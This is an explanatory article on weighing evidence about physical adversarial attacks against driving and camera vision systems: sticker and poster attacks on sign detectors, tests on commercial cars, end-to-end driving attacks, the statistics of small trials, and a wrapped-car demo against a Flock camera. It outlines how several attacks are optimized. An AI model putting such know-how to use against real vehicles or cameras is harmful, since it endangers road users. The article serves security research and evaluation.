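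That changed within about two months. In December 2017, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) presented stickers designed to fool YOLO. With the stickers on the sign, YOLO detected it only from close up. In the same month, three of the four skeptics published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which presented physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though the changes had to be large.

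The sticker team published its figures the following year in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). They filmed each altered sign, starting 30 feet away and stopping when it left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector missed it. They had designed the patterns for YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the patterns transfer to another detector.

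| Attack | YOLO v2 missed the sign | Faster R-CNN missed the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 frames (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |
| Poster over the whole sign, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Poster over the whole sign, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |

These results establish the narrow point that stickers can hide a stop sign from a standard detector. Under the majority vote that Lu's group proposed, YOLO would have missed the sign in all four tests, but Faster R-CNN would have found it in both outdoor tests.

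The results are much weaker evidence about cars. The recording began 30 feet (about 9 meters) from the sign, and a car at 25 mph needs about 10 meters to stop even if it brakes hard, so at that speed any detection would have come too late for the car to stop in time. The tables also give no miss rate for a plain sign. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that they had attacked the detector in isolation and called the effect on a full control system an open question. Wang, Xie and colleagues later tried the same sticker attack on commercially available cars.

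Some critics thought the argument over altered stop signs was beside the point. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) observed that a vandal could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and that self-driving cars must cope with missing stop signs anyway. That is a reasonable objection about harm, but it doesn't address whether the car misses the sign. A bag also hides the sign from people, so someone is likely to report it. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which attacked Faster R-CNN with altered stop signs, noted that a person would probably notice the changes but would not be fooled by them. Such a sign could stay up longer than a bagged one.

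### Running the full chain

Two later studies from the University of California, Irvine, tried the old attacks on a full software chain. In the first, a case study in their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues ran three stop-sign attacks, including the stickers and *ShapeShifter*, in a simulator under 45 combinations of speed, light and weather. *ShapeShifter* made the car cross the stop line, but only at 10 mph. The other two never did, although at 10 mph the detector missed the sign in 50 consecutive frames under each attack. The tracker had already accepted the sign before those frames, as in the first case of the worked example.

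In Wang and colleagues' 2023 study, attacks with success rates of up to 71% caused no violations until the researchers redesigned them.

The simulator discarded detections at random, at the miss rates the researchers had measured on a real road, rather than showing stickers to the simulated camera. This treats every frame as independent, so the simulated tracker probably had fewer long runs of missed detections than a real one would. The method may therefore understate the old attacks' strength.

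The result also depends on the software chain's settings. In the main test, the old attack on the newest detector, YOLO v5, caused no violations at 35 mph. When Wang and Luo's group reduced the car's braking from 6 m/s² to 3.4 m/s², the same attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open driving platform. Gentler braking needs more distance (about 36 meters instead of 20 at that speed, by the standard formula), so the car must register the sign from farther away, where the attack works best.

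Some of those violations may have had nothing to do with the attack. YOLO v5 found the plain sign in only 52% of frames between 30 and 35 meters. The comparison lists no control runs with a plain sign under gentle braking, which would have shown whether violations also happened without the attack.

The finding also doesn't apply to every object. The same group tested an earlier attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt to hide the person wearing it. Without redesign, the attack led to a simulated collision in about 47% of runs on average, and in every run at 30 and 35 mph with the oldest detector. The study therefore doesn't support the general claim that high misdetection rates do not cause accidents, even in the simulator it used.

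The redesign for stop signs accounted for how often each sign size appears in the camera's images, whereas earlier designers had treated all sizes as equally common. For a camera with focal length *f*, a sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears with a width of *s* = *fL*/*D*. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has roughly the width *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², so it appears about 30 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it appears 60 pixels wide. The redesign also optimized the patch only for the stretch from where the detector can first find an unpatched sign to where the car must brake.

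Using the realistic sizes alone raised the violation rate by about 20 percentage points on average, choosing the stretch alone raised it by 28, and doing both raised it by about 70. Results varied widely among the three redesigned attacks, which succeeded in 100%, 40% and 10% of runs at 25 mph. The third needed an extra adjustment to succeed at all. Each figure comes from ten runs.

A company can fairly cite this work to rebut someone who infers crashes from frame counts, but not as evidence that its own car is safe. The studies by Jia, Shen and Wang share several authors, so they are not three independent confirmations.

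Few other groups have done such tests. Shen and colleagues' survey found a system or vehicle test in 16 of 63 entries (25.4%), some of which come from the same paper. Only three papers used a real vehicle. The survey stops in 2021, so the share may have changed, but readers of older attack papers should assume a model-level test unless the paper describes a system or vehicle test.

### What a simulator or a model car leaves out

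A simulated crash injures nobody, and researchers can repeat the same approach hundreds of times. But simulations don't use a real camera, real light or a real road, and they usually don't run the software of any car on sale.

Shen and colleagues checked how much this matters for one attack by comparing the detector's results on 20 real approaches to an altered stop sign with its results in the simulator. The average correlation was 0.75, which they considered sufficient. But two sets of results can rise and fall together without being equal. A simulator that halved every detection rate would still correlate perfectly with the road, but its tracker might never accept a sign that a real car would. To rule this out, a reader would need the detection rates themselves, by distance.

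Small self-driving platforms let researchers test with a real camera and real movement at low cost. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran five types of attack on two of them, the JetRacer and the Yahboom ROSMaster X3. Each run had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight under attack. In four of the five types, the attacker was already inside the car's software or network, which is access that a sticker or projector doesn't give. From there, the attacker could change images, alter steering commands or slow the computer down.

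In the fifth type of attack, which was physical, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track, and the car steered strongly toward them. This agrees with what Nassi's group saw on a Tesla, but it adds little evidence about cars on sale. The authors acknowledge that their setup used only one camera, with no other sensors and no defenses, on a clearly marked track in controlled light.

The cars also drove at only 1 to 2 meters per second. With the same hard braking as in Wang's simulator, a car at 2 meters per second stops in about 35 centimeters, while one at 30 mph needs 15 meters. The model car can therefore detect an obstacle very late and still stop. Its steering errors also develop slowly enough for the system to correct them over the next few frames. A test at this scale can show that an attack on the camera affects how the car drives, but there is no simple way to calculate from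 it how large the effect would be on a full-size car.

### Why end-to-end models may change the picture

Most of the filtering described so far happens in the tracker, which an end-to-end network lacks. Many of these networks use camera images and a navigation target to predict a series of points for the car to drive through. A conventional controller then turns the points into steering and acceleration. The controller can still smooth out a sudden jump, but the network has no rule requiring six misses before it disregards a stop sign.

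The remaining factor is feedback from driving. If an error pushes the car to the left, the next image shows the lane from a different position, and a good network steers back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network corrects a tenth of the car's distance from the lane center every tenth of a second. If an attack pushes the car 2 centimeters sideways once, most of the error is gone after two seconds. If the attack repeats that push every tenth of a second, the car settles 20 centimeters off center. The direction and duration of an error matter more than the share of frames it affects, because repeated pushes in the same direction build up.

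A test on recorded video can't show how a steering error changes what the camera records next, because the video stays the same however the network steers. *UniAda* altered the pixels of recorded driving video, using full knowledge of three networks, and the average steering error on the most sensitive one reached 29.2 degrees. On a real drive, a drifting car's camera would have recorded different images from the second frame on, and the car might have recovered or drifted further.

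*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the closed loop. In the attack, a car with a large screen on its back drives in front of a self-driving car. The screen shows patches that the team optimized in advance to make the car behind turn left, turn right or go straight. A rear-facing camera records how the car behind responds, and if it doesn't turn sharply enough, the screen switches to a stronger patch. In a driving simulator, the attack diverted the car to a destination the attacker chose on 34 of 39 routes. The team also tried the attack on a small model car.

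According to Sun and colleagues, small biases accumulate as the car keeps replanning its path. The attacker also corrects its own mistakes, which a sticker can't do. Some errors persist. For example, once the car has taken the wrong turn at a junction, steering back to the center of the lane only keeps it on the wrong road.

This evidence comes from research networks, and the attack is hard to carry out. The attacker has to stay in front of the victim for much of the trip, and must either have the network's internal parameters or rely on an attack developed on another network transferring to this one. The attack still shows why a company with an end-to-end system can't apply the reassuring stop-sign results to its own system, since those results came from a chain with a separate tracker. The company would need to run closed-loop tests of its own system in which the attack lasts as long as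 a real one could, and record whether the car returned to its path.

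## Check whether the attack carries over to products on sale

A software chain that researchers assemble from public parts differs from the software in any car on sale. Outsiders can check most directly whether an attack carries over by driving a commercial car past the altered sign. Few have done so. Wang and colleagues reviewed six published attacks that used stickers or posters to hide or fake traffic signs. Their designers had tested two of the attacks on one commercial car model each and the other four on none.

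Wang's group then tested four cars and presented the results in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference. Their study is the best public evidence on whether sign attacks transfer to products, but it is easy to quote selectively, since an attack researcher can cite a 100% success rate from it and a carmaker can cite 6.67%.

### Four cars on a garage roof

The group tested four borrowed or rented cars, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year, and calls them C1 to C4. It lists five models, one of which is a decoy: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. C1 reads only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both, which makes five pairs of car and sign.

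Wang's group chose hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests, because these seemed the most likely to work on a car. The three that qualified were RP2, the stickers from Eykholt's group, and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the designers had released their code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks from the papers, with the designers' advice. On the research models used in those papers, the rebuilt RP2 scored 60.5% (compared with 63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). The failures that followed are therefore unlikely to be due to poor copies.

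For the cars, the group designed one version of each of the three attacks on YOLO v5 and another on Faster R-CNN, both research models. With five pairs of car and sign, this gave 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons. Each run began about 50 meters from the sign, farther away than the car could read a plain one, and the car approached at 5 mph, the garage's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it. These cars display a new speed limit only from that point on. The group ran each combination three times. In the control runs, also three for each pair, every car showed the plain sign every time.

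The table gives the number of combinations in which the attack hid the sign. For each combination, the attack worked in all three runs or in none.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, C3 and C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 (the Faster R-CNN version) | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 (the YOLO v5 version) | 0 of 6 |
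| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

The 6.67% represents two successes in 30 combinations. The authors compare it with the 51.6% average transfer rate in the original papers and call the difference almost an order of magnitude. The attacks clearly did worse on the cars, but the two percentages measure different things. RP2's 18.9%, for example, is the share of outdoor video frames in which its stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN. An attack counted toward the 6.67% only if it kept the sign off the display for a whole approach.

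The mix of signs also affects the overall success rate. Five of the six earlier attacks used only stop signs in their physical tests, but 18 of the 30 combinations here used a speed limit sign. For stop signs alone, the success rate is 2 in 12, or about 17%.

An average over four cars also isn't much use to someone who owns one of them. An attacker who could rent a C2 would try all six stop-sign patterns and keep the two that work. A regulator would probably want to know that published attacks hid the stop sign from one of the two cars that can read it. The maker of C3 could fairly say that none of six patterns hid a 25 mph sign from its car, though three runs of each pattern are limited evidence.

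Results on research models were a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had by far the highest transfer rate between research models, and its designers had reported a success against one unnamed car, but it failed in all ten combinations here. The choice of research model also mattered. RP2, which had the lowest transfer rate, worked on C2 only in the Faster R-CNN version, and SIB only in the YOLO v5 version. A carmaker that prints one pattern from a paper and sees no effect has tested only that pattern. To test the attack method, it would need to try versions designed on several research models.

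The authors estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They based this on sales of all five listed brands, including the decoy, which they didn't test, and untested models from the other four. If the decoy is Toyota, the four tested brands account for only about 19%. Even within C2, the result for stop signs did not carry over to speed limit signs, so it is safer to treat the study as evidence about four car models.

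The group reported its findings to the makers of all four cars, so a regulator trying to identify C2 could ask the five listed companies.

### How cars remember a sign

Wang and colleagues discovered spatial memorization while investigating why there were so many failures. They parked each car, held up a plain sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid it. After waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the empty spot.

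Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign after a full minute, far longer than the few seconds an ordinary tracker retains an object. C2, C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit as they passed the place where the sign had been. C2's stop-sign symbol stayed on until the car had passed. C1, which reads only stop signs, did not retain the sign in any of its 18 runs.

The design makes sense for speed limits. A new limit applies from the sign onward, so a car that reads the sign from 40 meters away has to store the number until it gets there.

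To allow for this memory, the authors replace the average success rate per frame with two measures. To derive them, let *d* be the distance from which the car can read a plain sign, *v* the car's speed, and *t* the shortest time the sign must be visible before the car stores it. The car covers *vt* meters in time *t*, so the approach contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) segments, and the car has one chance to store the sign in each. Let *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on be the attack's success rates in successive segments.

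A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, so its chance of success over the whole approach is a product:

*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so its chance of success is one minus a product:

1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

For example, if each attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five segments, the hiding attack, which must succeed in all five, works on about 3% of approaches (0.5⁵), while the appearing attack, which must succeed in at least one, works on about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵).

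Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one segment is independent of success in the next. That is doubtful, because a detector that misses a patched sign at 30 meters is probably more likely to miss it at 25. If each attack always succeeded or failed in all five segments together, both would work on 50% of approaches. Whether or not the segments are independent, a hiding attack's success rate over the whole approach can't be higher than its lowest segment rate, and an appearing attack's can't be lower than its highest. A reader with success rates broken down by distance can therefore learn a lot without the formulas.

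To apply their measures to the published attacks, the authors filmed printed signs outdoors from up to 30 meters away. Researchers usually report success rates for 5-meter stretches, which rarely match the segments, so the formula raises each stretch's rate to the power of the number of segments it contains. The table shows results for attacks that hide stop signs, first on the research model each attack was designed for and then averaged over six other models.

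| Hiding attack | Own model, by frame | Own model, whole approach | Six other models, by frame | Six other models, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 does badly over the whole approach because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters. The SIB paper also contains an appearing attack, which looks about a third as effective as the hiding attack when researchers count frames on its own model. But over the whole approach, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. A refinement raised RP2's per-frame success as an appearing attack by 22 percentage points but added only about 2 points over the whole approach, because the simpler version already succeeded 98.2% of the time.

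The figures depend heavily on *t*, which nobody outside the carmakers knows. The parked-car test showed that one second is enough for the car to store a sign, but it didn't establish the minimum. The authors therefore averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second, at speeds of 25 to 35 mph. For RP2 on its own model at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if the car needs a full second and about 2% if it needs half a second. The measures are more reliable for comparing attacks than for predicting how often one would work on a given car.

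### Does the memory explain the failures?

The authors suggest that memorization may be a major reason the attacks did so poorly on the cars. They note that the hiding attacks' average success rate across the six other research models falls from 39.1% when measured by frame to 12.6% when measured over the whole approach, much closer to the 6.67% they found on the cars.

The two cars that read stop signs are evidence against this explanation. If memory were the main protection, a hiding attack should work better on C1 than on C2, because C2 memorizes stop signs and C1 doesn't. Even if C1 reads the sign early on, it won't keep displaying the symbol for long once the attack starts to work. Yet all six patterns failed on C1 in all 18 runs, and two of them fooled C2.

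Something else must have protected C1. Its detector may be better, or it may differ more from the research models. Detectors can differ a lot. In the table above, RP2 does better over the whole approach on the six other models (14.5%) than on the model it was designed for (6.6%). An attack can produce an average like that if it nearly always works on one or two models and hardly ever on the rest, much as it worked on C2 but not on C1.

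Results from two cars can't rule out memorization as a contributing factor. All 18 speed-limit combinations failed, but they all involved cars with the memory, so there was no car without it to compare. The authors say they don't know why C2 was more vulnerable than research models, or why only its stop-sign function was affected. Their guesses include a need to reduce false alarms and a long delay before new detector designs reach cars. They do have a good argument that the cars didn't take the signs from a map, since no map would show a temporary sign on a garage roof.

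The parked-car method could help settle the question. A tester could show C3 a patched speed limit sign for one second at 10 meters, hide it, drive past the spot, and repeat this at 20, 30 and 40 meters. Since the car stores any sign it reads, the display would show at which distances the attack failed. If the attack failed at only one distance, the car probably needed its memory to defeat it. If the attack failed at all four, the detector would have resisted the pattern even without the memory.

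For now, a company can't cite spatial memorization as proof that its car resists hiding attacks, because C2 has it too.

### What a 5 mph test leaves out

A slower car takes longer to complete its approach, so the approach has more segments and the camera has more chances to store the sign. The table applies the formulas to a 50-meter approach by a car that needs one second to store a sign. The hiding attack succeeds in 90% of segments and the appearing attack in 10%.

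| Speed | Time to cover 50 meters | Hiding attack works | Appearing attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 22.4 seconds | 9% | 91% |
| 15 mph | 7.5 seconds | 46% | 54% |
| 25 mph | 4.5 seconds | 62% | 38% |
| 35 mph | 3.2 seconds | 71% | 29% |

The same hiding attack would fail on most approaches in the garage but succeed on most at 35 mph. The example probably exaggerates the difference a little, because the runs began farther away than the cars could read a plain sign. With a reading distance of 30 meters, the attack would succeed on 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 82% at 35 mph. Slow tests may therefore understate how often hiding attacks succeed and, by the same reasoning, overstate how often appearing attacks do.

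The 28 failures are less reassuring than they look, since some of those patterns might work at road speed. The two successes look more serious. By the formula, an attack with a success rate of about 97% per segment has only a 50% chance of hiding a sign for 22 seconds, yet two patterns hid it for that long in all three attempts.

Wang and colleagues had a good reason to drive at 5 mph, which was safety. But when they discuss limitations, they cover the small number of runs, the unknown causes and the possible use of maps, and don't mention the effect of speed. They could have estimated it, because their formulas include speed and they used 25 to 35 mph when they applied those formulas to research models.

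The calculation has its own weaknesses. If neighboring segments tend to succeed or fail together, speed matters less than it does in the table. Motion blur could also raise or lower the success rate in each segment. And a driver who has noticed a stop sign slows down for it, which gives the camera extra time over the last few meters. The table fits drivers who haven't noticed the sign, and they are the ones who need the symbol on the dashboard.

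Only a test at road speed can settle this, and carmakers have tracks where they can run one. If a company reports that an attack failed on its car, a reader should ask how fast the car was going and whether the company also drove it past an unaltered sign at that speed.

### A newer attack that worked on cars

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report attacks that transfer well. Only one of the six discussed here includes a test on cars that people can buy.

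*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes that test. It presents an appearing attack called DiffSign, which uses an image generator that draws pictures from a written description. The attacker describes a traffic sign with something wrong on it, such as a ghost in place of the word STOP. The software repeatedly adjusts the generator's input until YOLO v5 detects the picture as a stop sign, while a second score keeps the picture close to the described ghost. The result looks more like street art than the colored noise of earlier posters.

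The false stop sign, printed as a 60-centimeter poster and filmed in sunlight from up to 30 meters away, fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames. In a digital comparison across eight detectors, DiffSign had an average success rate of 82.7%, compared with 17.0% for the older SIB poster. The SIB poster succeeded 98.6% of the time on the model it was designed for but less than 10% of the time on most of the others.

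The researchers then tested the attack on two unnamed cars from leading brands. One car can't read stop signs, so they tested it with a poster that imitates a 5 km/h speed limit sign. For the other car, they used a poster that imitates a "Children Crossing" sign. They drove past each poster ten times, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away and cleared its memory of the sign, as Wang's group recommends. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

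This is strong evidence that appearing attacks can work on products, as the formulas would suggest, but it has gaps that matter when generalizing. The paper doesn't give the speed of the cars, which matters because a slow approach favors this kind of attack. It also doesn't report control runs with a similar but unoptimized poster. On research models, removing the part of the method that targets the detector reduced the success rate to below 1%, but a commercial sign reader may be less strict. Mobileye's add-on device, for example, accepted signs in every color. The two studies also share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

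Most people wouldn't mistake the posters for real signs, but many might find them odd. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, and 41% thought it was something they might see in daily life.

An attack that puts a false sign on a car's display also won't necessarily make the car brake. In a simulator, DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs, but SIB's appearing poster never did, because the detector recognized it only from about 15 meters, too late to affect the car's decision. Even if an appearing attack needs only one detection to put a symbol on the dashboard, it may need an early one to change how the car moves.

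### What high transfer rates between research models mean

The other five papers tested only research models. Their headline figures range from almost no transfer to 100%, partly because the authors define success differently.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three driving models that describe the scene in words and recommend an action. In a driving simulator, they put patches on a bus shelter and a billboard to make the models recommend unsafe actions, such as accelerating toward a pedestrian. They report transfer rates of 73% to 91%, but each rate is the success rate on a new model divided by the success rate on the model for which the team designed the patch. The 91% comes from dividing 65.2% by 71.7%. In the crosswalk scenario, the success rates on new models were 58%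 to 72%. The team also recorded how often each model gave unsafe advice without any patch, but its results tables omit those figures, so a reader can't tell how much of the 65.2% the patch caused.

Attacks are sometimes tested on the same models they were designed on. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch designed on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN together, then tested on those two and a third detector, SSD. Only the SSD result measures transfer to an unseen model. The patch lowered SSD's average precision, a standard accuracy score, to 32.1, compared with 52.1 for a plain white patch and 37.5 for an older patch designed on YOLO v5 alone, a modest improvement on the older patch. The researchers also printed their patches and filmed them in real scenes, but did not test a vehicle's own system.

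A paper can also define success so loosely that almost any attack qualifies. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) attacked four end-to-end driving models by altering the pixels of their camera images, and counted an attack as successful whenever the model's driving score fell at all. In one test, a patch of random texture had a 100% success rate against a model even though the model's collision rate did not change.

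The driving scores, which run from 0 to 1, are more informative. An alteration designed on one of the four models, GTRS-DP, reduced that model's score from 0.87 to 0.09. It reduced the scores of two closely related models only from 0.86 to 0.78 and from 0.84 to 0.80, though the success rate was 100% for both. Bouzidi and colleagues found almost no transfer between these models and the fourth, which has a different design. They attribute this mainly to differences in how the models process images. The fourth model has a different backbone (the part of a network that turns an image into features for the rest to use) and works at a lower resolution, so the same altered pixels reach it in a different form.

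Sun and colleagues designed the patches for their screen-on-a-car attack using one driving network, then tried them on two versions of a related network. The patches worked about as well as when the attacker knew the target network exactly. The networks have the same type of backbone but differ in their later stages. The researchers meant the test to represent a car whose software has changed since the attacker obtained a copy.

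*The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches placed along the edge of a sign and reports transfer of up to 74% between sign classifiers. Transfer was limited when the target classifier had a different design from the rest. The tests also used only patches that had already fooled the model they were designed on, so 74% overstates how often an attacker's first attempt would carry over.

Many commercial teams may start from a public backbone and train it further on their own images, and outsiders usually can't tell which backbone they used. If a company says that attacks on research models are irrelevant to its product, a regulator can ask in confidence which public models the product's network resembles or is based on, and whether the company has tested attacks designed on those models. Wang's group had to guess, and for each of the two attacks that worked on C2, only one of their two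 guesses was right.

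## Ask how much the number of trials can show

Driving a real car past a sign repeatedly takes time and an empty road, so tests on products often involve few runs. Wang's group, for example, made three runs for each combination of car, sign and pattern. Three successes out of three are not decisive, because an attack that fails more often than it works can still produce them.

### What a row of successes or failures proves

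Three successes in three runs show only that an attack's true success rate is above about 37%. At a true rate of 37%, all three runs would succeed about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), and at any lower rate this would happen less often. By convention, statisticians rule out the rates at which a result this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time, and call the boundary a one-sided 95% confidence limit. By the same calculation, three failures in three runs show only that the true rate is below about 63%.

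If all of *n* runs succeed, the lower limit is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*. If none succeeds, the upper limit is one minus that number.

| Runs, all with the same result | If all succeed, the true rate is above | If none succeeds, the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

When many runs all fail, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limit. You can do this in your head when a spokesperson mentions a number of tests.

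The limits apply equally to researchers and companies, but they usually need to prove different things. A researcher who says an attack *can* work needs only one genuine success. A researcher who says it works more than half the time needs at least five successes in a row, or a longer series with some failures. McAfee's 25 misreadings in 43 tests put the true rate for the tape above roughly 45%, so its claim about that camera rests on a reasonable number of tests.

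A company that says its cars are "not affected" is claiming a rate close to zero, which takes far more runs to support. It needs 29 failed attacks in a row to show that the attack works less than 10% of the time, and 299 to show less than 1%. If its test plan allows for one successful attack, it needs 46 and 473 runs instead. A company that finds 299 runs too expensive can still honestly claim to have shown a rate below 10%.

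Whether a 10% success rate is good enough depends on how many cars drive past. If 1,000 cars of the affected model pass an altered sign each day, a 10% rate means 100 errors a day and a 1% rate means 10.

### "Improved" takes fewer runs than "fixed"

If a newer Mobileye camera misread McAfee's tape as often as the old one did (58% of the time), it would read the sign correctly four times in a row only about 3% of the time (0.42⁴). Four correct readings are therefore fair evidence that the newer camera is better, but the tape could still fool it on up to 53% of passes. A very limited test, like McAfee's of a newer car, may show an improvement but cannot show that the fault is gone.

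A company also has to show that it tested a working copy of the attack. If its engineers printed the pattern badly or put the tape in slightly the wrong place, even 299 correct readings wouldn't show whether the fix works. The company can check its copy by trying the same sign on the old version first. If the old version misreads the sign about as often as the researchers reported and the new version doesn't, the fix is the likely reason.

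### Thirty runs in one afternoon are not thirty independent tests

All the limits above assume that each run's result is independent of the others. Runs with one car on one afternoon are not independent, because they share a camera, print, road and weather, and have nearly the same light. If the low sun washes out the pattern, it will do so on every pass.

The standard statistical correction for this is to divide the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs in each session and *r* measures how alike the results within a session are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If *r* is 0.5, an invented but plausible value, thirty runs in one afternoon give as much information as about two independent runs. The same thirty runs spread over ten afternoons, with three on each, give as much as 15.

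A three-second video at 30 frames a second contains 90 frames but shows only one approach to the sign, so "hidden in 80 of 90 frames" describes a single drive.

More runs with the same setup also can't show what happens in a different one. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) criticized papers on hiding people from cameras for making broader claims than their tests supported. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020), it called for tests in varied surroundings on people of different heights, weights and body shapes, including people with mobility aids. The equivalent for a traffic sign would be to test several cars of the same model with separately printed signs, on different days and in different light.

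### Control runs

Control runs matter because cameras also miss ordinary signs. If a car misses a plain stop sign on half of its approaches, it will miss three in a row about one time in eight with no attack. If it misses on only 5% of approaches, that chance falls to about one in 8,000. A handful of attack runs can therefore be convincing if there are enough control runs to show that the car rarely misses a plain sign.

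Three control runs are only slightly better than none. Suppose a car reads a plain sign on all three passes and misses an altered one on all three. If the alteration made no difference and the car happened to miss three signs out of six, all three misses would fall on the altered sign by chance one time in 20.

The timing of the control runs matters too. If a team makes all its control runs at noon and all its altered runs at dusk, the fading light could explain any difference in the results. The team can avoid this by alternating the two.

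To find out why an attack worked, the tester needs a second control besides the plain sign, with an ordinary alteration of the same size, such as random stickers or a sheet of plain vinyl. If plain vinyl also hides the sign, the attack worked merely by covering the sign, and the designed pattern added nothing.

### Chosen videos and missing failures

If an attack works on 10% of passes and a team films 20 passes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The video of that pass will look the same as a video of an attack that never fails. Similarly, if an attack works on 90% of passes, a company that films 20 has an 88% chance of recording at least one on which its car reads the sign correctly.

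Leaving out failed runs of the final design is more serious than leaving out failed designs, because it inflates the success rate. A researcher at the technology company Two Six Technologies published an account of two failed designs that were omitted from the paper on hiding people from a detector. Their omission hides how hard it was to find a design that worked, but it doesn't undermine the claim that the final one does.

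Readers can ask either side for a list of every run with the tested design, including the ones that went wrong, and for the number of runs planned. The planned number matters because a team that keeps driving until the attack works, and then stops, will always finish with a success.

### The wrapped Toyota

A demonstration on August 7, 2026, raised most of these problems. Bill Swearingen, a security professional, runs noRecognition, a project that prints adversarial patterns meant to stop camera software from detecting a person or a car. At the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, he and the video producer Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of the patterns past a roadside camera from Flock Safety. The company's cameras photograph passing vehicles so that police can check their license plates. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated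 pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective."

The most widely repeated figure was about 31 million tests. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) makes clear that these were digital tests, which Swearingen ran to find out which kinds of patterns confuse detectors. They were steps in a search, so they can't be counted as 31 million trials of the pattern on the Toyota. A long search also makes fresh trials of the selected pattern more necessary, because a poor pattern can pass by luck. If someone tests a million poor patterns three times each, and each pattern has a 1% chance of escaping detection in any one test, about one of them will escape all three times.

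Swearingen also reported success against all 11 open-source detectors he had tried, including software associated with Flock's readers. He told Fast Company that beating a single model was "a solved problem" but that he was still looking for one pattern that works across many, so his report doesn't show that one pattern defeats all 11. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that Swearingen took apart the model file from Flock's own cameras, which gave him better access than most academics have. Success against that file is more relevant to the product than success against an unrelated research model, but it is still a result about the model alone.

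Only the drive tested the camera itself. One success in one run puts the true rate above 5%, assuming the camera would otherwise have detected the car. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, wrote that the patterns "can successfully prevent" detection, and that the camera recorded the Toyota but its detection software logged nothing. The text of Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* was more careful than its headline, noting that this was "still a single test" with no video yet. All three articles rely on the interview Swearingen gave to the news site TechCrunch, so they don't confirm one another. None of them identifies who read the camera's output or mentions a run with an unwrapped car.

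Donut Media's video answered part of this a few weeks later. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the team did run the Yaris unwrapped, and the camera was more than 90% confident that it was a vehicle. According to Swearingen, the camera saves no photo if its confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the car with the pattern on its bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too.

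Carscoops doesn't report how many passes there were or which of them, if any, was the Def Con drive. If the Toyota had clear windows at Def Con, the same kind of wrap worked there and failed in the video. If its windows were covered, the August reports left out the most important condition.

| What the reports contain | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| About 31 million digital tests | Swearingen searched for a long time | How often a finished pattern works |
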